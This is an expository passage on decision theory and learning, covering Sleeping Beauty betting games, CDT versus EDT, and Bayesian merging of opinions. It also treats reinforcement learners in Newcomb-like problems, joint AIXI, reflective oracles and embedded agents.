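If earnings depend jointly on the decision rule and the beliefs, one could score the two as a pair. Conitzer (2015) does this for the Sleeping Beauty problem in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday, so she can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* say one half, because she has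 learned nothing unexpected. *Thirders* say one third, because over many repetitions only a third of wakings follow heads.

Beauty now presses Left or Right each time she wakes. After heads, Left pays 3 and Right pays nothing. After tails, Right pays 2 at each waking and Left pays nothing. Before the toss, a plan to press Left is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5, and a plan to press Right is worth ½ × (2 + 2) = 2.

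- A halfer who follows CDT values Left at ½ × 3 = 1.5 and Right at ½ × 2 = 1. She presses Left and averages 1.5.
- A thirder who follows CDT values Left at ⅓ × 3 = 1 and Right at ⅔ × 2 = 1.33. She presses Right and averages 2.

A halfer who follows EDT also averages 2, so we can't conclude that halfers have the wrong belief. She treats pressing Right now as evidence that she presses it at the other waking too, so she values Right at ½ × 4 = 2 and presses it.

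Conitzer's other examples catch out EDT. In one, Left pays 5 after heads instead of 3. In another, a three-sided coin lands heads, tails or edge. Beauty wakes once in a red room on heads, once in a blue room on tails, and once in each room on edge. (The colours are added here for clarity.) Left pays 3 at a waking on heads or tails, and Right pays 2 at each waking on edge. Her average earnings are:

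| Beauty's belief and rule | Left pays 3 | Left pays 5 | Three-sided coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Halfer, CDT | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Halfer, EDT | 2 | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Thirder, EDT | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| *Best possible plan* | *2* | *2.5* | *2* |

Conitzer proves that a thirder who follows CDT does as well as possible in every *additive* game, meaning one where her choice at each waking adds its own amount to her total and doesn't affect what happens at other wakings. The thirder who follows EDT goes wrong because she gives tails extra weight for having two wakings, and then also counts the payoff from both.

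In games that are not additive, an agent can earn more by holding a false belief. In another of Conitzer's games, Beauty always wakes three times. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she believes that her choices at the other two wakings match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If both are Right, it raises her total from nothing to $100. Under CDT, she should therefore press Right. She reasons this way at every waking, so she gets $100 instead of the $200 she would have received by never pressing Right.

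Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, the player plays this game, and on tails, she gets $100 for each press of Left. A CDT agent that correctly assigns 99% to heads presses Right throughout and averages $99. An agent that has the probabilities backwards, and is 99% sure of the simple game, presses Left throughout and averages $201. Conitzer calls the second agent lucky, since its false belief saved it from some costly reasoning.

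In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) look for beliefs that would make CDT choose the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might think there is a 50% chance that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make her prediction. If it is, taking one box causes her to fill the real box. Under CDT, the expected value of taking one box is then higher by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

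The argument generalizes to many other problems, including some where nobody runs a simulation. Under certain conditions, there are beliefs the agent could have about "which one am I?" that make the best advance plan acceptable to CDT. One condition is that the response of the predictor, or of whoever else responds to the agent, varies continuously with the probabilities of the agent's acts. If the response can jump, no reasonable way of assigning these beliefs works in every case. Where such beliefs exist, an observer who sees an agent take one box can't tell whether it follows EDT or combines CDT with an unusual view of where it is. This doesn't settle whether the unusual view is true. If the predictor only studied the agent's handwriting, it is hard to see why the agent should think it might be inside the predictor's head.

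### Whether earnings should decide

Greene offers the fullest case for judging rationality by results. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who tests what a drug does instead of deducing it from first principles. He models his approach on that of the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people in separate rooms to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched. Orthodox game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, and players who choose at random match half the time. Most people say heads, so they match much more often. Schelling concluded that the rule that works best is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

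Greene's thought experiments have three conditions. The agents' beliefs must match the objective chances, since it would be unfair to fault a theory for an agent's misinformation. The agents must have unlimited time and brainpower. Nobody may reward or punish them simply for the theory they use, since that would make the test worthless, like a drug trial in which someone poisons the patients who take the drug.

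An experimenter must also decide what to vary. If she varies the act and keeps the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both of Newcomb's boxes gets $1,000 more than they would have by taking one. If she varies the decision theory, starting before the prediction, people whose theory recommends one box tend to get the million. Greene thinks the two camps' fundamental disagreement is about what to vary rather than how to define expected utility. He prefers to vary the theory, because it seems odd that being rational should leave someone worse off when her beliefs, abilities and luck are no worse than anyone else's.

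Greene isn't defending EDT. In a variant where the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both, so their followers end up poor. Greene wants a *success-first* theory that does well in that case too and still permits smoking in the smoking lesion case. He examines proposals by David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Christopher Meacham, on which agents should follow plans they made earlier or would have wanted to make. He isn't fully satisfied with any of them. McClennen's theory, for example, requires the agent to have actually made a resolution earlier, so it can't help someone who first hears about the prediction when the boxes are already in front of her.

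The two rooms are a problem for Greene's first condition. A CDT agent certain of left has beliefs that match the chances, and so does one certain of right. Both qualify as subjects for his experiment, but CDT's score depends on which one is tested.

In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni objects more generally that one can't choose between beliefs and decision theories by asking which perform best, because the dispute is about what it means to perform better under uncertainty. He also rejects the common practice of starting from a firm verdict about a case and looking for a theory that gives that verdict. He compares this to a friend who feels strongly that he should play a casino game and infers from this that his chances of winning must be good. An intuition that one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem may point to a reason, such as that choosing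 isn't a matter of arranging good news for oneself, but one then has to ask whether that reason is convincing by itself.

DiGiovanni is right that a table of earnings needs interpretation. Someone has to decide which problems to include, how to weight them and what to hold fixed, and Weatherson's *x* shows that an irrelevant payoff can reverse the result. But the objection has less force when a procedure does badly however one runs the comparison. In the Adversarial Offer, a causal theorist can still dispute the buyer's average loss of $0.25, because it comes from probabilities conditional on the buyer's choice, and CDT and EDT disagree about whether those should guide him. Oesterheld and Conitzer added Monday's offer partly for this reason. There, an agent who follows CDT pays 20 cents when he could have paid nothing, and one can see that this is worse without a theory of expected value.

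DiGiovanni thinks some reasons need no further support, for example that people should prefer A to B if A would certainly cause better consequences. Applying this reason to single acts supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but applying it to whole plans counts against the CDT buyer, because refusing on both days certainly leaves him 20 cents better off than paying on Monday. His defender will say that he can't choose the whole plan on Monday, since he knows he would give in on Tuesday.

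## Whether learning makes beliefs about one's own choices accurate

Comparing decision rules would be easier if agents with different priors reached the same beliefs after enough experience. Subjective Bayesians often hope for this, and a famous theorem supports them under one condition. But beliefs about one's own choices may not meet that condition, or may concern things the theorem doesn't cover.

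### When priors stop mattering

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem in 1962. If an agent learns by Bayes' rule, and its prior gives a probability above zero to everything that has a real chance of happening, then with probability 1 its forecasts approach the true probabilities as it observes more. Mathematicians call this *merging of opinions*, because two agents who meet the condition also come to agree.

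One way to meet the condition is to have a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and to give each some probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and three people watch it:

- Fay thinks it is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 70% of the time.
- Gus considers the same two hypotheses but gives the true one only 1%.
- Hana thinks it is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 40% of the time. She gives the truth no probability at all.

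If exactly 70% of the tosses so far have landed heads, their forecasts for the next toss are:

| Tosses so far | Fay | Gus | Hana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 51.0% | 48.8% |
| 50 | 69.7% | 57.6% | 49.9% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 69.5% | 50.0% |

Gus started out almost sure of something false, but after 100 tosses he nearly agrees with Fay. Hana has become almost certain that the coin is fair, and more tosses will only make her more certain.

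A poor prior causes only a limited amount of error if it doesn't exclude the truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes a bound that uses a logarithmic measure of error. An agent's expected total error, over all the forecasts it will ever make, is at most −ln(*w*), where *w* is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. This bound is 0.69 for Fay and 4.6 for Gus. Hana's total error grows without limit, by about 0.08 with every toss.

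Even someone who spreads her prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin violates the condition, because she gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 70%, or any other exact figure. If the true frequency is 70%, her forecasts for the next toss still approach 70%. So an agent can learn to make good short-range forecasts under weaker conditions than the theorem's.

### Acts the agent never tries

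The theorem covers what an agent will observe given how it actually behaves, but not what it would have observed if it had acted differently.

Suppose a commuter drives over a bridge every day, and her commute takes 40 minutes. She is certain that it would take 60 minutes through the tunnel, but it would take 25. She correctly predicts that she will take the bridge and when she will arrive. Nothing she sees contradicts her belief about the tunnel, so she loses 15 minutes a day for as long as she keeps commuting.

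Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this kind of situation a *self-confirming equilibrium* in 1993. Each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs match everything she observes, but they may be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently.

A little doubt can be enough to make the commuter try the tunnel. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the tunnel took 25 minutes, trying it would add an expected 16.5 minutes to that trip. It would also give her a 10% chance of saving 15 minutes on every later trip, or 1.5 minutes per trip on average. She should try the tunnel if she expects to make more than 11 further trips. But if she believed the tunnel was likely to collapse, no realistic saving would justify trying it. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs "dogmatic" and note that the ordinary value of information often isn't enough to overcome them.

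### When every hypothesis is wrong

Hana's certainty that the coin was fair is typical of learners who have ruled out the true hypothesis. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, such a learner comes to believe whichever of the remaining hypotheses fits the data best.

When the agent's acts affect the data, which hypothesis fits least badly depends on what the agent does, and what it does depends on which hypothesis it believes. In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* as a point where the agent chooses the best act given its beliefs, and its beliefs favour the hypotheses that fit the resulting data least badly.

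For example, in a gentler version of Death in Damascus, a tax inspector replaces Death, so the man can play every day. The inspector predicts the man's choice of city with 99% accuracy and goes to the city he predicts. The man earns 10 on days when he avoids the inspector and nothing otherwise. But he believes that the inspector chooses a city at random, with some fixed probability *x* of going to Aleppo, and he tries to learn *x* from experience. All his hypotheses are wrong, because they treat the inspector's choice as independent of his own.

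If the man goes to Aleppo on a fraction *f* of days, the inspector is there on a fraction 0.01 + 0.98*f* of days, which is also the best-fitting value of *x*. The man then prefers whichever city the inspector has visited less often. The inspector follows him there, the totals even out, and the man ends up dividing his time equally between the cities.

By then he is right about how often the inspector visits each city, but he expects to earn 5 a day and actually earns 0.1. He may notice that the inspector has caught him on 99 days out of 100, but he has to attribute this to bad luck, since none of his hypotheses explains it. Suppose he could pay 1 to choose his city by a coin toss that the inspector can't foresee. He would average 4 a day, but he would turn the offer down because he thinks he already gets 5. He wouldn't learn the coin's value even by trying it, because under all his hypotheses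 it makes no difference how he picks his city.

### Learning from rewards in Newcomb-like problems

An agent might avoid this trap by having no theory of the inspector. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which acts bring reward. A common type, the *value-based* learner, keeps an estimate of each act's reward, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others.

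*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how such learners behave when payoffs depend on the agent's *policy* as well as its act. A policy gives the probability of each act in each situation. In one example, the makers of a self-driving car test careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, so they treat the car as usual and careful driving looks good. Once everyone knows that these cars are always careful, people start to cut in front of them.

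Their version of Newcomb's problem has 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability *p*, the opaque box is full with probability *p*. The average payoffs are

- One box: 10*p*
- Both boxes: 10*p* + 5
- The policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

Whatever *p* is, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both more and more often. As it does so, the opaque box is full less and less often. The learner ends up with *p* at 0 and earns 5, whereas always taking one box would have earned it 10. Its final estimates are accurate because, for an agent with that policy, taking one box pays 0 and taking both pays 5.

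Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning the learner couldn't do better by switching acts while the prediction of its policy stayed the same. They assume the learner eventually takes the act with the highest estimated value almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Several standard methods meet the second assumption if the learner never stops experimenting, adjusts its estimates at suitable rates, and faces payoffs that change smoothly with its policy.

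If the learner stops experimenting, only the acts it still takes must yield equal rewards. An agent that always takes one box meets this weaker condition because it takes only one act. Such an agent could earn 10 indefinitely because it hadn't learned that taking both boxes yields more, and learning this would reduce its earnings.

The theorem is also relevant to the two rooms, where a CDT agent earned $10 or $20 depending on what it expected to do. Suppose the predictor now reads the agent's policy instead of foreseeing each choice. Going left always, going right always, and going right one time in three are all ratifiable. A learner that starts out nearly always going left, and sometimes tests the right room, finds it empty on nearly every visit because the predictor has put the money on the left. It correctly concludes that the right room is a bad choice for an agent like itself, and it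 ends up earning about $10. A learner that starts out going right ends up earning about $20. Their initial tendencies still affect what they earn after any amount of experience, though neither learner is wrong about what each room pays under its policy.

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. A learner that always takes the act with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments, never settles because it can't follow that policy. A *softmax* learner can follow it, since its probabilities change gradually with its estimates. In simulations of a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, softmax learners reliably found that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

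Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts where softmax learners almost surely never settle. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each act equally often, but a learner close to that policy tends to drift away from it. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if a loss is ten times as large as a win. In their simulations of that game, the learner kept switching its favourite move at longer and longer intervals, but they couldn't prove that the switching would never stop.

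### What has followed

Earlier writers studied learners that score whole policies instead of single acts. According to Bell and colleagues, such learners usually come to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. In the Newcomb problem above, a learner that compared long runs of each policy would find that one-boxing averages 10 and two-boxing 5. It is unclear how practical this approach is in larger problems, which have far more policies than acts.

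In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that also compares policies. Infra-Bayesian agents can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and they pick the policy that does best in its worst case among those hypotheses. In a Newcomb problem with $1 and $10, the agent followed the best policy, taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The experiment supports choosing between policies instead of acts, but it isn't evidence that an agent could learn from experience to do well in Newcomb's problem.

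Another of their experiments shows how much damage a bad prior can do before learning corrects it. An agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. One pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the agent also has some chance of losing 1,000 when it plays the better machine. The researchers measured *regret*, which is how much less an agent earns on average than it would with the best policy for its world.

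| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |

The Bayesian in the second row gave the truth a prior probability of 1%, so it hadn't ruled the truth out, but it mostly learned about the trap by falling into it. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't need a probability for the world being risky, but its caution hurt its performance a lot when nearly all the worlds were safe.

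### Joint AIXI

An agent could try to satisfy the merging theorem by starting with a prior so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is an idealized agent of this kind. Roughly speaking, its prior covers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI exactly. AIXI also treats its own acts as coming from outside the world it is learning about, much as a video game player does.

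In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine *joint AIXI*, a variant of AIXI that uses a single universal prior to predict both its own acts and its *percepts*. A percept is what the agent observes after an act, including any reward. The agent chooses the acts with the highest expected reward conditional on performing them, so it follows a form of EDT.

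None of the hypotheses in joint AIXI's prior describes its real policy, because the programs in that prior cannot compute what the agent will do. The merging theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs about its own choices will become accurate.

Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1, and its percept is a copy of that output. For some infinite sequences of acts, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount at infinitely many steps. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever it does, because it gives the copying environment a fixed share of its prior and doesn't treat its own acts as evidence about which environment it is in.

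A toy case illustrates how acts can get in the way of learning about percepts. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses:

- Percepts always copy acts, and each act is a coin toss.
- Percepts copy acts 60% of the time, and acts follow a pattern that predicts them with 90% confidence.

When the act fits the pattern and the percept copies the act, the copying hypothesis assigns that result a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the pattern hypothesis assigns it 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The pattern hypothesis therefore becomes more probable relative to the copying hypothesis, even though it is worse at predicting percepts.

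If a program can generate the sequence of acts, a universal prior contains a third hypothesis, on which acts follow the pattern and percepts always copy them. That hypothesis soon outweighs the others, and joint AIXI learns the rule. The bad sequences must therefore be ones that no program can generate.

Wyeth and Hutter also show that joint AIXI learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment, whatever sequence of acts it performs, if the universal prior is *normalized*. Some programs in the prior stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalizing scales these probabilities up at each step until they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

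Both results allow for the worst possible sequence of acts. But Joint AIXI chooses its own acts, and it may never produce one of the bad sequences. Nobody knows whether it does, so it may fail to learn about its world.

### Putting the agent inside its own prior

If an agent's prior leaves out its own policy, adding that policy may not fix the problem. The policy depends on the prior, so it may change when the prior is enlarged, and the enlarged prior may not include the new policy. The same problem arises when two agents try to predict each other. If one adds the other's policy to its prior, its own policy may change, and the other then has to revise its prior too.

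Game theorists call this the *grain of truth* problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of an infinitely repeated game come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if each assigns some probability to what the others will actually do. It is hard to find a broad set of policies that also contains the best replies of players who think the others might use any policy in the set.

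*Reflective oracles* solve the problem in theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is this program's chance of outputting 1 above 50%?", even when the program consults the same oracle. A program could ask this question about itself, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the chance is exactly 50%. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and there is no contradiction.

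With such an oracle, a set of policies can include agents that reason about the whole set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a set that contains every computable policy as well as the relevant Bayes-optimal ones. It proves that agents that reason with this set come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium if they all use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent try actions that it would otherwise avoid.

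Wyeth and Hutter think this approach neatly resolves the problems they found with joint AIXI. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle with successively better guesses, though it can't tell when a guess is good enough. They say the serious limitation is that the agents still need unlimited computing power.

Meulemans and colleagues apply the idea to *embedded* agents, which treat themselves as part of the world. Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour and that of any other agents. If the agent's prior doesn't exclude its actual universe, its forecasts of both its percepts and its own acts become accurate. The prior must also give every act some probability after every possible history, because the agent uses EDT and would otherwise face the problem of zero-probability acts.

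This condition differs from Fay's in the coin example, where the coin's bias didn't depend on her opinion of it. Changing an embedded agent's prior may change how the agent behaves, and therefore which universe is the true one. Meulemans and colleagues still construct priors that meet the condition, using reflective oracles or a related device of their own.

Their work builds on Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that also predicts its own actions but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. An embedded agent can connect the two. For example, if it thinks another agent resembles it, it can use its own choice as evidence about what the other will do.

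### Accurate predictions and good payoffs

Most of these results guarantee accurate predictions. Fewer guarantee anything about payoffs, and those guarantees are often weak.

| Result | Accurate predictions? | Good payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging theorem | Yes, if the prior doesn't exclude the truth | No guarantee |
| Value-based learners | Yes, if they settle and keep experimenting | Ratifiable policy, which may be a poor one |
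| Learners that score policies | Only of what each policy pays | Best of the policies they consider |
| Infra-Bayesian agents | No guarantee | A minimum, if the truth is among the cases considered |
| Normalized joint AIXI | Yes, of percepts in deterministic environments | No guarantee |
| Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle | Yes, in the long run | Nearly the best reply to the other agents |
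| Embedded agents | Yes, if the prior doesn't exclude the true universe | Best by their own beliefs |

The last entry guarantees very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies optimal and that experience will never contradict. An agent can act foolishly forever because it believes anything else would be disastrous, like a commuter who avoids the tunnel because he thinks it will collapse. The guarantee is stronger in repeated games where the players know their payoffs and see each other's moves. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in such games, players with false beliefs about untried moves still behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium, though that equilibrium may be bad for everyone.

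Embedded agents can also earn very different amounts depending on their priors, even if each prior leads to accurate predictions. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but both start with the same probability that it is. They believe that if they aren't copies, their policies were drawn independently from a wide range of possible policies.

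An agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, and 2 more if the other cooperates than if it defects. Let *c* be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy. The agent's own cooperation makes the other's cooperation more likely by *c*, so under EDT it cooperates when 2*c* is more than 1, that is, when *c* is above one half.

Suppose both agents start with *c* below one half, so they defect. Because they always make the same move, *c* rises, but it may never pass one half, since two unrelated agents that both happened to be defectors would produce the same history. Say a policy drawn from the range has a 20% chance of defecting forever against a defector. If *c* starts at 30%, it would climb towards 68% if they kept defecting, so at some point it passes one half, and from then on the agents cooperate and earn 2 a round. If *c* starts at 10%, it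 never gets above 36%, so they defect forever and earn 1 a round. In both cases the agents learn to predict each other's moves and their own, but the agents that start at 10% never work out that they are copies.
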